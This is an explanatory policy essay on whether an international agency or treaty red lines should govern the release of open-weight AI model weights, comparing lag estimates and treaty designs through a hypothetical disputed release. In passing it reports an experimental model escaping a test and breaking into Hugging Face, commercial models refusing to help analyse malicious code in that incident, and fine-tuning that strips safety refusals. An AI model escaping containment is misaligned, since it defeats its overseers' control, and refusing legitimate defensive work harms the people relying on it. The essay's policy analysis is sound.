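# Should an international body decide whether powerful AI model weights are released?

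## Why a release in one country reaches every other

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Companies in several countries, above all China, now publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best in the world, and the files cross borders as easily as any other download. Governments and researchers therefore disagree about who should decide whether a model's weights are published. Developers currently decide, within any limits their own governments set. Some proposals would give all or part of that decision to an international body or agreed procedure.

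### What a developer gives up by publishing

Training is the expensive part of making a model. The developer runs the model over huge quantities of text and adjusts its weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. The finished weights are a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies that file gets the result of the training without paying for it again. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and code private, so outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. This is why "open source", the everyday name for such models, is usually inaccurate.

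Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host, so every request passes through the provider's computers. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that this lets the developer update filters, watch for patterns of abuse, revoke a user's access or shut the whole system down. Many grades of access lie between a secret model and a fully open one, but Zhang puts the decisive break at the point where the public can download the weights, after which the developer can do none of these things.

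Once a developer has published a model's weights, others can distribute the model without any further decision by the developer. Any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialist hosts such as Together AI, can offer a published Chinese model to its customers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Licence terms do not reliably restrict use abroad. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese users allegedly used them for military purposes anyway, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

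Many of the models that cross borders are useful. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and no provider can alter or retire a model the hospital depends on. Hall gives an example from security work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the main platform where developers share models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

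### Why nobody can take it back

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. This account has some credibility because part of the team works at Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM series of open-weight models, and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

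A government can order a hosting site on its territory to delete a model's weights, but it cannot find every copy that people have already saved to private disks. One remaining copy is enough to start the distribution again.

The model's built-in protections, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, also fail once the weights are released. Filters that run on the provider's servers are not included with the weights. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals learned in training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it briefly on new examples. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have defeated state-of-the-art versions of this with as few as ten unrelated training examples.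 Most users don't need to do any of this work, because one skilled team can remove the protections and republish the model for everyone else to download.

There are two partial exceptions. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data. Fine-tuning is far less effective at restoring that missing knowledge than at removing a trained refusal, although a user can still supply the information when running the model. The largest models also need substantial hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier releases to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Commercial hosting seems to weaken that reassurance, since a user who only wants to run the model can rent access to it.

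Fixes made after a release reach only the people who install them. The provider of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, but the provider of an open-weight model has to publish a new file, and the old one still works. A careful company will install the fix, while someone who wants the flaw will keep the old file. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper on enterprise use that protections run by a provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once organisations hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

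### How far open models trail closed ones

The best models are still closed, so for a time a new capability is available only under a provider's controls. Estimates of how long this lasts differ, mostly because they measure different things.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by four months on average. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in 5% of resampled scores. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to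 six months. The true lag may be longer still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and the comparison omits the most capable closed models when laboratories don't release them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber capabilities. It puts two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind leading closed models. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, where GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older and V4-Pro matched one five months older. The upper figure comes from simulated networks. On one of these, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months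 earlier.

V4-Pro did worse on that network than the headline range suggests, falling short of a closed model that was seven months older and not itself at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It adds that a model may stall on a network because it lacks cyber skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan, and the results do not show which. AISI also warns against assuming that open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

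An entry of 16 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on a cyber version of the index. This newer estimate is at the long end of AISI's range. About half a year is a fair working figure for cyber. None of these estimates covers biology, and the general index should not be used as a substitute.

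AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same controls. Defenders have to work quickly. In late October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

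### Who decides now

Developers decide whether to release their models' weights, and their approaches differ. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered wider access through a service, and it published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. In early December 2026, DeepSeek posted a policy with conditions for opening the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

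DeepSeek's policy has three levels, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that scores below the strongest existing open-weight model can be released after routine evaluation. One that matches or beats that model, but stays below the frontier, needs a further analysis against a list of unacceptable outcomes. At the frontier, DeepSeek will not publish unless the analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety, which the company records internally. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) reported these details in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) and noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. A developer can withdraw a rule it wrote for itself, and such a rule does not bind other developers. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company may judge a model too dangerous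 to publish while another freely publishes it after minimal evaluation.

National law limits what companies can release. Beijing can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, as Tech Policy Press argued in August 2026. Its inaction over DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 suggests that officials did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk, whatever China's draft export rules eventually require. In the United States, the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of new frontier models but reportedly exempted open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have both recognised restricting open release as one of the strongest protections available, but that there is no clear procedure for doing so.

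No international body has the authority to decide whether model weights are released. The European Union comes closest to a regulator above the national level. Its AI Act covers open-weight models, but it governs the European market and doesn't let the EU decide whether a Chinese company releases weights in China. The Paris AI summit of February 2025 produced a declaration that endorsed open-source AI but did not address the most advanced models. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. A United Nations scientific panel on AI has since called for shared risk thresholds. Tse and colleagues cite that call and add that nobody has yet worked out thresholds specific to open-weight models, so a new international body would have no agreed standard to apply.

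### Four powers an arbiter could hold

"International control" can mean very different things, and much of the disagreement over an arbiter turns on which power its supporters have in mind.

- **To advise** is to examine a model and publish a finding, which the developer may ignore. National testers already do this to each other's models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though still well below the strongest closed American models.
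- **To certify** is to declare that a model meets an agreed standard. A certificate stops nobody from publishing. It gains force when hosts, buyers or governments turn away models that lack one.
- **To veto** is to forbid publication, so that a developer who publishes anyway breaks a rule.
- **To enforce** is to prevent or punish the breach, for instance by fining the developer, ordering hosts to remove the files or cutting off the supply of chips.

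One body need not hold all four. Özcan and colleagues group international oversight bodies with the experts and institutes that assess models and set thresholds, and leave enforcement to governments and security agencies. An international body set up this way could have a legal veto and still depend entirely on the developer's home country to enforce it. Timing also matters more than in most kinds of regulation, because penalties after publication may deter the next developer but can't undo the release. A veto therefore protects other countries only if someone can enforce it before the weights are uploaded.

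### A disputed release

Suppose a developer in country A has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training computation) and plans to publish its weights in 30 days. A's AI security institute, the government body that tests advanced models, finds the cyber risk acceptable, but country B's institute does not.

The invented model would be very large for an open release. It used about 34 times the 5.8×10^24 FLOP that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2026. It would be less unusual among closed models. Epoch estimates 6.6×10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5×10^26 for Grok 4, though it labels these figures speculative. Training computation matters here because several proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount above which a rule applies. But it does not reliably indicate what a model can do. Kimi K2.5 scored about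 the same as Grok 4 on Epoch's index, using roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation if the estimates are right.

The two institutes can disagree without either having made a mistake. They might run identical tests and get identical scores, but still disagree about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. They might assume different attackers, and Zhang finds that testers often don't state which attackers they assume. Or B's hospitals and power companies might run older software. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability can be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, depending on how well each can absorb the harm, and an open-weight release reaches every country with an internet connection.

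Under present arrangements, A's finding determines whether the weights can be released, if A's law requires a finding at all. B can publish its own results, ask A's government to intervene, and warn its own companies to fix what they can within the 30 days, but neither A nor the developer is required to wait. B can also forbid hosts in its territory to carry the model, though this would do little to stop an attacker who downloads the weights elsewhere.

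## The case for an international agency that licenses releases

In the disputed release, country A makes the decision, but country B shares the risk. Supporters of an international agency would move the decision to a body in which both countries have a say. Several have drafted detailed plans for such a body, including one that specifies the voting rules. But most of the plans regulate how models are trained and barely cover whether their weights are published.

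### Why the decision might belong above the national level

The argument starts from the claim that countries cannot keep the harm from AI inside their own territory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals and found that researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules for this reason and two others: competing governments may neglect safety, and AI hardware comes from a global supply chain, so checking one country's compliance probably takes help from others.

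The next premise is that nobody can take back a release. B's objection therefore matters only if it has force before the upload.

The most permissive country therefore sets the risk for all the others. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument about AI development in general, saying that if only cautious countries stop, the rest will carry on. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. Publishing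 a model's weights removes even that delay, because other countries can download the model on the day the most permissive government allows its release.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten countries each host a developer with an equally dangerous model, and each government has a 5% chance of wrongly approving publication. If the governments make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one model gets out is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A single agency with the same error rate, ruling once on all ten models, would have a 5% chance of letting them out. The 40% figure is too high for the real world because governments share tests and read each other's findings, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Still, one government can release a dangerous model however cautious the others are. Centralising the decision also has a drawback. If a world agency wrongly blocks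 a useful model, nobody can get a similar one from another country, as they may be able to when only one government blocks it.

Supporters conclude that the decision should be made above the national level. An international agency would help only if it could bind the most permissive country, because other countries would be no better off if that country could ignore it. A treaty that listed forbidden capabilities in advance would also bind that country, so supporters need a further reason to prefer an agency. Their reason is that nobody can write a rule precise enough to apply without interpretation. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they accept that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use a compute threshold instead. Such thresholds go out of date as training methods improve, and someone has to keep revising them.

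An agency that licensed individual releases would also need a reliable way to test models. Scholefield and colleagues report that evaluation is still an immature science, and they cite a 2024 statement by Britain's AI security institute that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. With such weak evidence, the agency's decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. It would probably refuse a release if the developer had to prove it safe, and approve it if the objector had to prove it dangerous. Righetti expects that officials will have to prove danger. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove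 safety, though they admit that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions.

### Four designs

The most detailed design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the agency's approval. Scher and colleagues describe a version with the same compute thresholds but a very different council.

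*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and adds a lower threshold of 10^21 above which states would have to regulate developers. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that would permit training above a compute threshold unless AI security institutes found the risk unacceptable. They reviewed proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, but leave the choice to the institutes.

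*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could support one another. National regulators would oversee the largest training runs. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their work, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would deny advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project.

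| | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scholefield and colleagues | Miotti | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Threshold chosen by AI security institutes | Regulation above 10^21 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Scrutiny above 10^26 FLOP, rising over time |
| Who decides | ISIA secretariat under a 15-member Executive Council | International network of AI security institutes | Member states, until they negotiate an agency | National regulators |
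| Voting rule | Majority; two-thirds for exemptions | None for a split between institutes | Left to later negotiation | None needed for a single regulator's decision |
| Inspection | Continuous at declared chip clusters; challenge inspections elsewhere | Routine or challenge inspections, perhaps by an international body | States report their own hardware and negotiate access for outside evaluators | Data-centre audits, in time inspections |
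| Consequence of a breach | Loss of AI hardware, sanctions, military action as a last resort | States enforce the pause | States enforce the ban and report suspects to the UN Security Council | No advanced chips for countries without certified regulation |
| Publishing weights | No clause | No clause; the pause covers "development" | Ban on "transfer" and "possession" above the cap | National approval of "deployment" |

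### Control of training and control of release

The ISIA would control releases mainly by controlling training, since a developer cannot release a model it was unable to train. Scher and colleagues prefer to act at this stage because once a dangerous model exists, governments must also control its use, which takes more invasive measures. Preventing the training also removes the risk that someone steals the weights.

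This indirect control does not cover models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They concede that governments cannot stop people from using the many whose weights are already public, and aim only to prevent large modifications. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the compute the treaty would allow. Yet people could still copy and run it, and a developer with an unpublished model of the same age could still publish it. This is a serious omission for a government worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker can do harm just by running a capable model.

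Miotti comes closest to proposing an explicit ban on release. Member states would prohibit the "transfer" and "possession" of systems above the cap, as well as their development and use. Publishing weights transfers them to anyone who wants them, and everyone who downloads them possesses them. The many people who already hold copies of Kimi K2.5 would therefore become offenders. The proposal has no procedure for approving a particular release, though a future agency could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely. Miotti also wants states to rehearse emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, but the example given is withdrawing access to its online interface, which works only for a closed model.

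Belfield describes a licence called "release gate regulation". In time, regulators could decide whether to authorise the deployment of a high-risk model after independent tests, and could require more tests, stronger protections or further training first. The gate would work on an open-weight model only if "deployment" included publishing the weights. It would also be national, so in the disputed release, A's regulator would approve and the weights would go out. The international agency could cut off A's chips by refusing to certify A's regulation as a whole, but that is a penalty for a lax system, and A's regulator may have followed every rule. The penalty would also have less effect on a country that makes its own chips, and Scher and colleagues note that China has a growing domestic supply chain.

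The conditional treaty has another problem with the disputed release. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, member states must pause the model's development, but a developer who had finished training could argue that there was nothing left to pause. Better drafting could fix that. The disagreement between the institutes would be harder to resolve, because Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a rule for deciding between A's finding and B's. They report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so institutes would probably have to accept each other's results, and B would then have to accept the finding it disputes.

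An agency that really licensed releases would therefore have to combine Miotti's reach over transfers, Belfield's case-by-case approval and a council like the ISIA's to settle disagreements. It could leave closed models alone, which MIRI's could not. Scher and colleagues justify a halt by the risk of human extinction, which they consider unacceptable even at 10%. They acknowledge that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A government that feared only misuse of published weights would accept those losses for a much broader ban than it needed.

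### The disputed release before the ISIA

Suppose now that the ISIA treaty is in force and that A and B have both joined.

The developer would have broken the rules long before announcing the release, because its training run of 2×10^26 FLOP was 200 times the legal limit. The Executive Council can exempt an activity from the limit by a two-thirds vote if the agency's Director-General considers it safe. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, and an exemption would be hard to justify for a general-purpose model that anyone could download. Without an exemption, A was required to prevent the run, or to report and halt it once discovered.

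The developer could not have trained the model using only unmonitored hardware either. The treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, training this model would have taken 400 years. The developer must have misused a monitored data centre or hidden a large one, and B would be complaining about that, whatever the two institutes thought of the cyber risk.

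B would notify A, the Director-General and the Executive Council of its complaint. A would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If B was not satisfied, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which needs a majority of the Council (eight of its 15 members). A would then have 24 hours to open the site to inspectors both countries had approved. If the Council voted promptly, inspectors could arrive about a week after the complaint, leaving about three weeks of the 30 days before publication.

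If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, order A to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions. It could also impose "restrictions on AI activities", which might include an order to keep the weights private, though the draft doesn't mention one. The other penalties are badly suited to preventing a release. They reduce A's ability to train more models, but the developer has finished training and can upload the weights from an ordinary computer.

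If A refused to comply, other members could take Protective Actions on their own initiative, including cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. B would need credible evidence that someone in A was trying to build superintelligence, but the treaty presumes this whenever a developer trains above the limits without authorisation. B would not need the Council's permission, because the Council reviews each action only after it has begun. A could not escape by leaving the treaty, since withdrawal requires 12 months' notice and the surrender or disabling of its large chip clusters. These threats might well persuade A to stop the developer. But if the developer uploaded the weights during the dispute, a strike on the data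 centre would not undo the release.

The outcome changes if the developer trained the model before the treaty took effect. Training it would not have violated the treaty, and the draft does not restrict publishing it. B could still show that the model was dangerous, but it would have no rule to invoke.

The agency would apply its ordinary procedure to a smaller model. Suppose the developer planned a training run of 5×10^23 FLOP after the treaty took effect. A would have to report the run in advance, hand over the training code and give agency staff supervised access to the data. The agency could refuse the run if it did not get enough access. It could also ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if it saw worrying abilities. It could still test the finished model, but it would use the results only to revise the treaty's thresholds and definitions, and the developer would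 be free to publish the model.

A lawyer might argue that one other clause could be used to stop a release. It bars members from helping to share research that the agency has banned, including by "publishing" it, and the weights of a model made with a banned training method might count as such research. That would be a weak basis, and it would not apply to a model trained by permitted methods. So the most detailed of the four designs would let the agency punish an illegal training run severely, but it gives the agency no procedure for settling the disagreement between A and B about the cyber risk of a finished model.

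### Who would control the agency

The power to decide releases would be valuable to whoever held it. A government whose companies sell access to closed models would benefit if the agency kept free competing models off the market. That government could present blocking them as a safety decision, and if tests were still as uncertain as they are now, other members would struggle to prove otherwise.

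The ISIA draft spreads votes across an Executive Council to limit this danger. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms, chosen for regional balance. Each member has one vote and no veto, although the five permanent members could form a majority with only three others. The agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

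By contrast, Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, each of which can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. They argue that this reflects who holds power over AI, and that an agreement with fewer decision-makers is easier to adjust. The terms are much worse for other countries. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the technical body passes all its information to those two governments. A French or Indian developer would have to show its training code and data to inspectors from the home countries of its strongest competitors.

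The vetoes would also let China or the United States block action against itself. An inspector from each country must approve a training run, so either country can stop one. But the Council needs consensus to order a challenge inspection or act on a violation, so either country can block those steps too.

Scher and colleagues also answer the charge that their agreement would help authoritarian governments. They accept that officials could abuse the power to centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse. On the present course, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. They suggest shared control between states, narrowly defined powers and transparency to guard against abuse at home.

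That reply depends on superintelligence being close, and is much weaker as a defence of licensing releases. Publishing weights spreads access to a model, so an agency that forbids publication leaves the model with the company that made it. Supporters of licensing would do better to argue for an agency with a small remit. Belfield expects that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies, because only they will be able to afford frontier training runs. But a capable model does not always need so much computation. Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 on Epoch's index, falls well below Belfield's computation threshold. An agency that watched only the largest runs would have few opportunities to abuse its power, but would also miss some of the models it was meant to control.

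### Whether it could decide in time

An agency might also be too slow. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly half a year on cyber tasks, so a decision that took a year would come after other developers had caught up.

MIRI's drafts address this with short deadlines. The Director-General of the ISIA can change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council has 24 hours to look for consensus before it votes. Scher and colleagues took much of their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but cut the time limit for answering a complaint from ten days to five, which they think may still be too long.

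A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when it passes. In the ISIA draft, a training run may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. Scher and colleagues allow no run above the lower threshold without written approval, however long the inspectors take. A licensing agency would face the same choice with higher stakes, because nobody could undo a release. An overworked agency would let models through if a missed deadline counted as approval, but if it counted as refusal, the agency could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason.

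Short deadlines would not speed up the creation of the agency, and this part of the objection is much harder to answer. Belfield expects the four institutions to take years or decades, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Both reply that governments can build up in stages. Belfield thinks the existing AI security institutes and summits are a start. Scher and colleagues would begin with joint declarations and information-sharing between the United States and China, then add advance notice of major training runs. They also suggest that Washington work with Beijing now on standards for open-weight models that might help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. These steps could be useful in themselves, but none would give B a vote on A's release.

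Changing the treaty later could also be slow, because giving the ISIA explicit power over releases would take an amendment, which any member state could block. In the two-power version, the United States and China could add this power by agreeing between themselves, without a vote by the other members.

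## The case for treaty red lines

A treaty could set red lines without creating an agency. States would agree in advance on capabilities or uses that none of them will allow, and each government would enforce the ban on its own developers. A developer could publish any model that stays within the red lines without the prior approval that a licence requires, and no foreign official would have to read its training code. Governments give up less power this way, so supporters expect more of them to sign. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched in September 2025, describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree.

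### What the signatories asked for

Much of the drafting has come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Hinton and Yao as signatories from both Beijing and a later meeting in Venice.

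IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Beijing, proposes five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do these things. Nor should any system "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Developers would have to show that their models do not cross these lines. Governments would register large models and training runs in their own countries, and international auditors would check each country's rules. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets.

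IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which the scientists issued in Venice, added that developers should make their case to domestic authorities. Participants at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai repeated the call for red lines, according to the *Special Edition* of the newsletter aisafetychina.

The Global Call has a longer and more varied list of supporters, though no government signed it. More than 300 prominent people did, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, as did more than 90 organisations. The individual signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate. The organisations include Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models.

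The organisers define red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They don't endorse any particular line, but they offer examples. Some concern uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which the United States and China already say they oppose. Others concern a system's capabilities, and one would ban deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction".

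Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call mentions model weights. The Beijing statement calls for governments to have ways to "stem distribution" of dangerous models, and one of the Global Call's example red lines would ban the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Lawyers and developers could disagree about whether these phrases cover publishing weights.

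The latest IDAIS statement, signed in London in April 2026 by Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and others, is much more direct (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). The signatories want governments and developers to set cyber thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release, through a "legal compact" instead of voluntary promises alone (full text in Tsinghua University, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). They consider delay particularly important for frontier open-weight models because nobody can reverse the release. But they don't say which countries would join the compact or who would rule on a disputed model.

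### The 2026 deadline

The Global Call urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, a deadline they will almost certainly miss.

The organisers had hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a list of clear, verifiable red lines when it met in Geneva in July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for worldwide controls at the meeting, and the next session is in May 2027 (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*). In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

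Governments met again in November with more modest aims. At the meeting, led by France, they and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed independent evaluations and ways to interrupt dangerous models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. A power to interrupt a model would also do little about copies of published weights. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to create a framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* explained that the summit wasn't meant to produce a treaty or binding rules. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation would require common baselines for frontier systems and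 common methods for evaluating risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Earlier talks on a single red line suggest that one year was optimistic. The UN began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, and efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on them recently suffered a setback, discussed in Goldberg's interview in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

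There has been some progress on what the lines should cover. The Global Call's organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, came up at all of their workshops. Such a list is easier to agree on than the point at which a particular model becomes too dangerous to publish.

### Turning one line into a release rule

One possible red line is that a model must not give serious help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. An official can't apply that rule to a finished model without knowing what counts as serious help and how to measure it. The rule below uses invented numbers to show what a treaty would have to specify.

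The treaty could test models with a randomised controlled trial rather than a quiz about biology. Scholefield and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial, which they take from Luca Righetti, of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. A real trial would have to use harmless laboratory work that needs comparable skills. Testers would randomly assign untrained volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model. The model would cross the line if it raised the share of volunteers who finished the work by 10 percentage points.

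The treaty would have to specify what the first group can use. If that group could also use existing open-weight models, the trial would measure marginal risk, and a model that added nothing new would pass. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If five models each raised the success rate by eight points over the one before, the total rise would be 40 points, and none of them would have crossed the line. Comparing every model with the internet alone avoids this. Once one dangerous model is public, though, the rule will also block others that add little to the danger.

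The volunteers would need a copy of the model with its built-in protections removed, since a real novice could download one. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case, so testers must also modify the weights as an attacker would. Before the trial, testers would train away the model's refusals and fine-tune it on biology. They would also give it search tools to make up for any knowledge the developer had filtered out of the training data. The treaty would have to specify how much computation, data and expert time testers could use, because more resources would probably produce a more dangerous model.

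Attackers would also have years to improve on what the testers managed in a few weeks. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, but they don't say how much lower. Suppose the treaty halves the limit for open-weight models, from 10 points to five.

Someone must also decide what to do when the result is unclear. Several companies faced this decision with closed models in 2025. They couldn't rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with stronger protections, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Such protections are much weaker for an open-weight model.

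Tse and colleagues propose that developers suspend a release that crosses a red line, and restrict or stage one whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions. They leave the classification largely to developers, and accept that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model. The London signatories want authorities to have early access to models that might be biologically dangerous, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". They propose that leading AI countries build this testing capacity at home, which would leave the decision with A in the disputed release.

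### The disputed release without a judge

Suppose A and B have both ratified this rule, and their institutes now disagree about biology instead of cyberattacks. The developer still plans to publish in 30 days.

A's institute runs the trial with 100 volunteers in each group. Five finish the work using the internet alone, and 12 finish with the modified model. The rise of seven points is over the limit of five. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 15 points, so the model may have given no help, or three times as much as the treaty allows.

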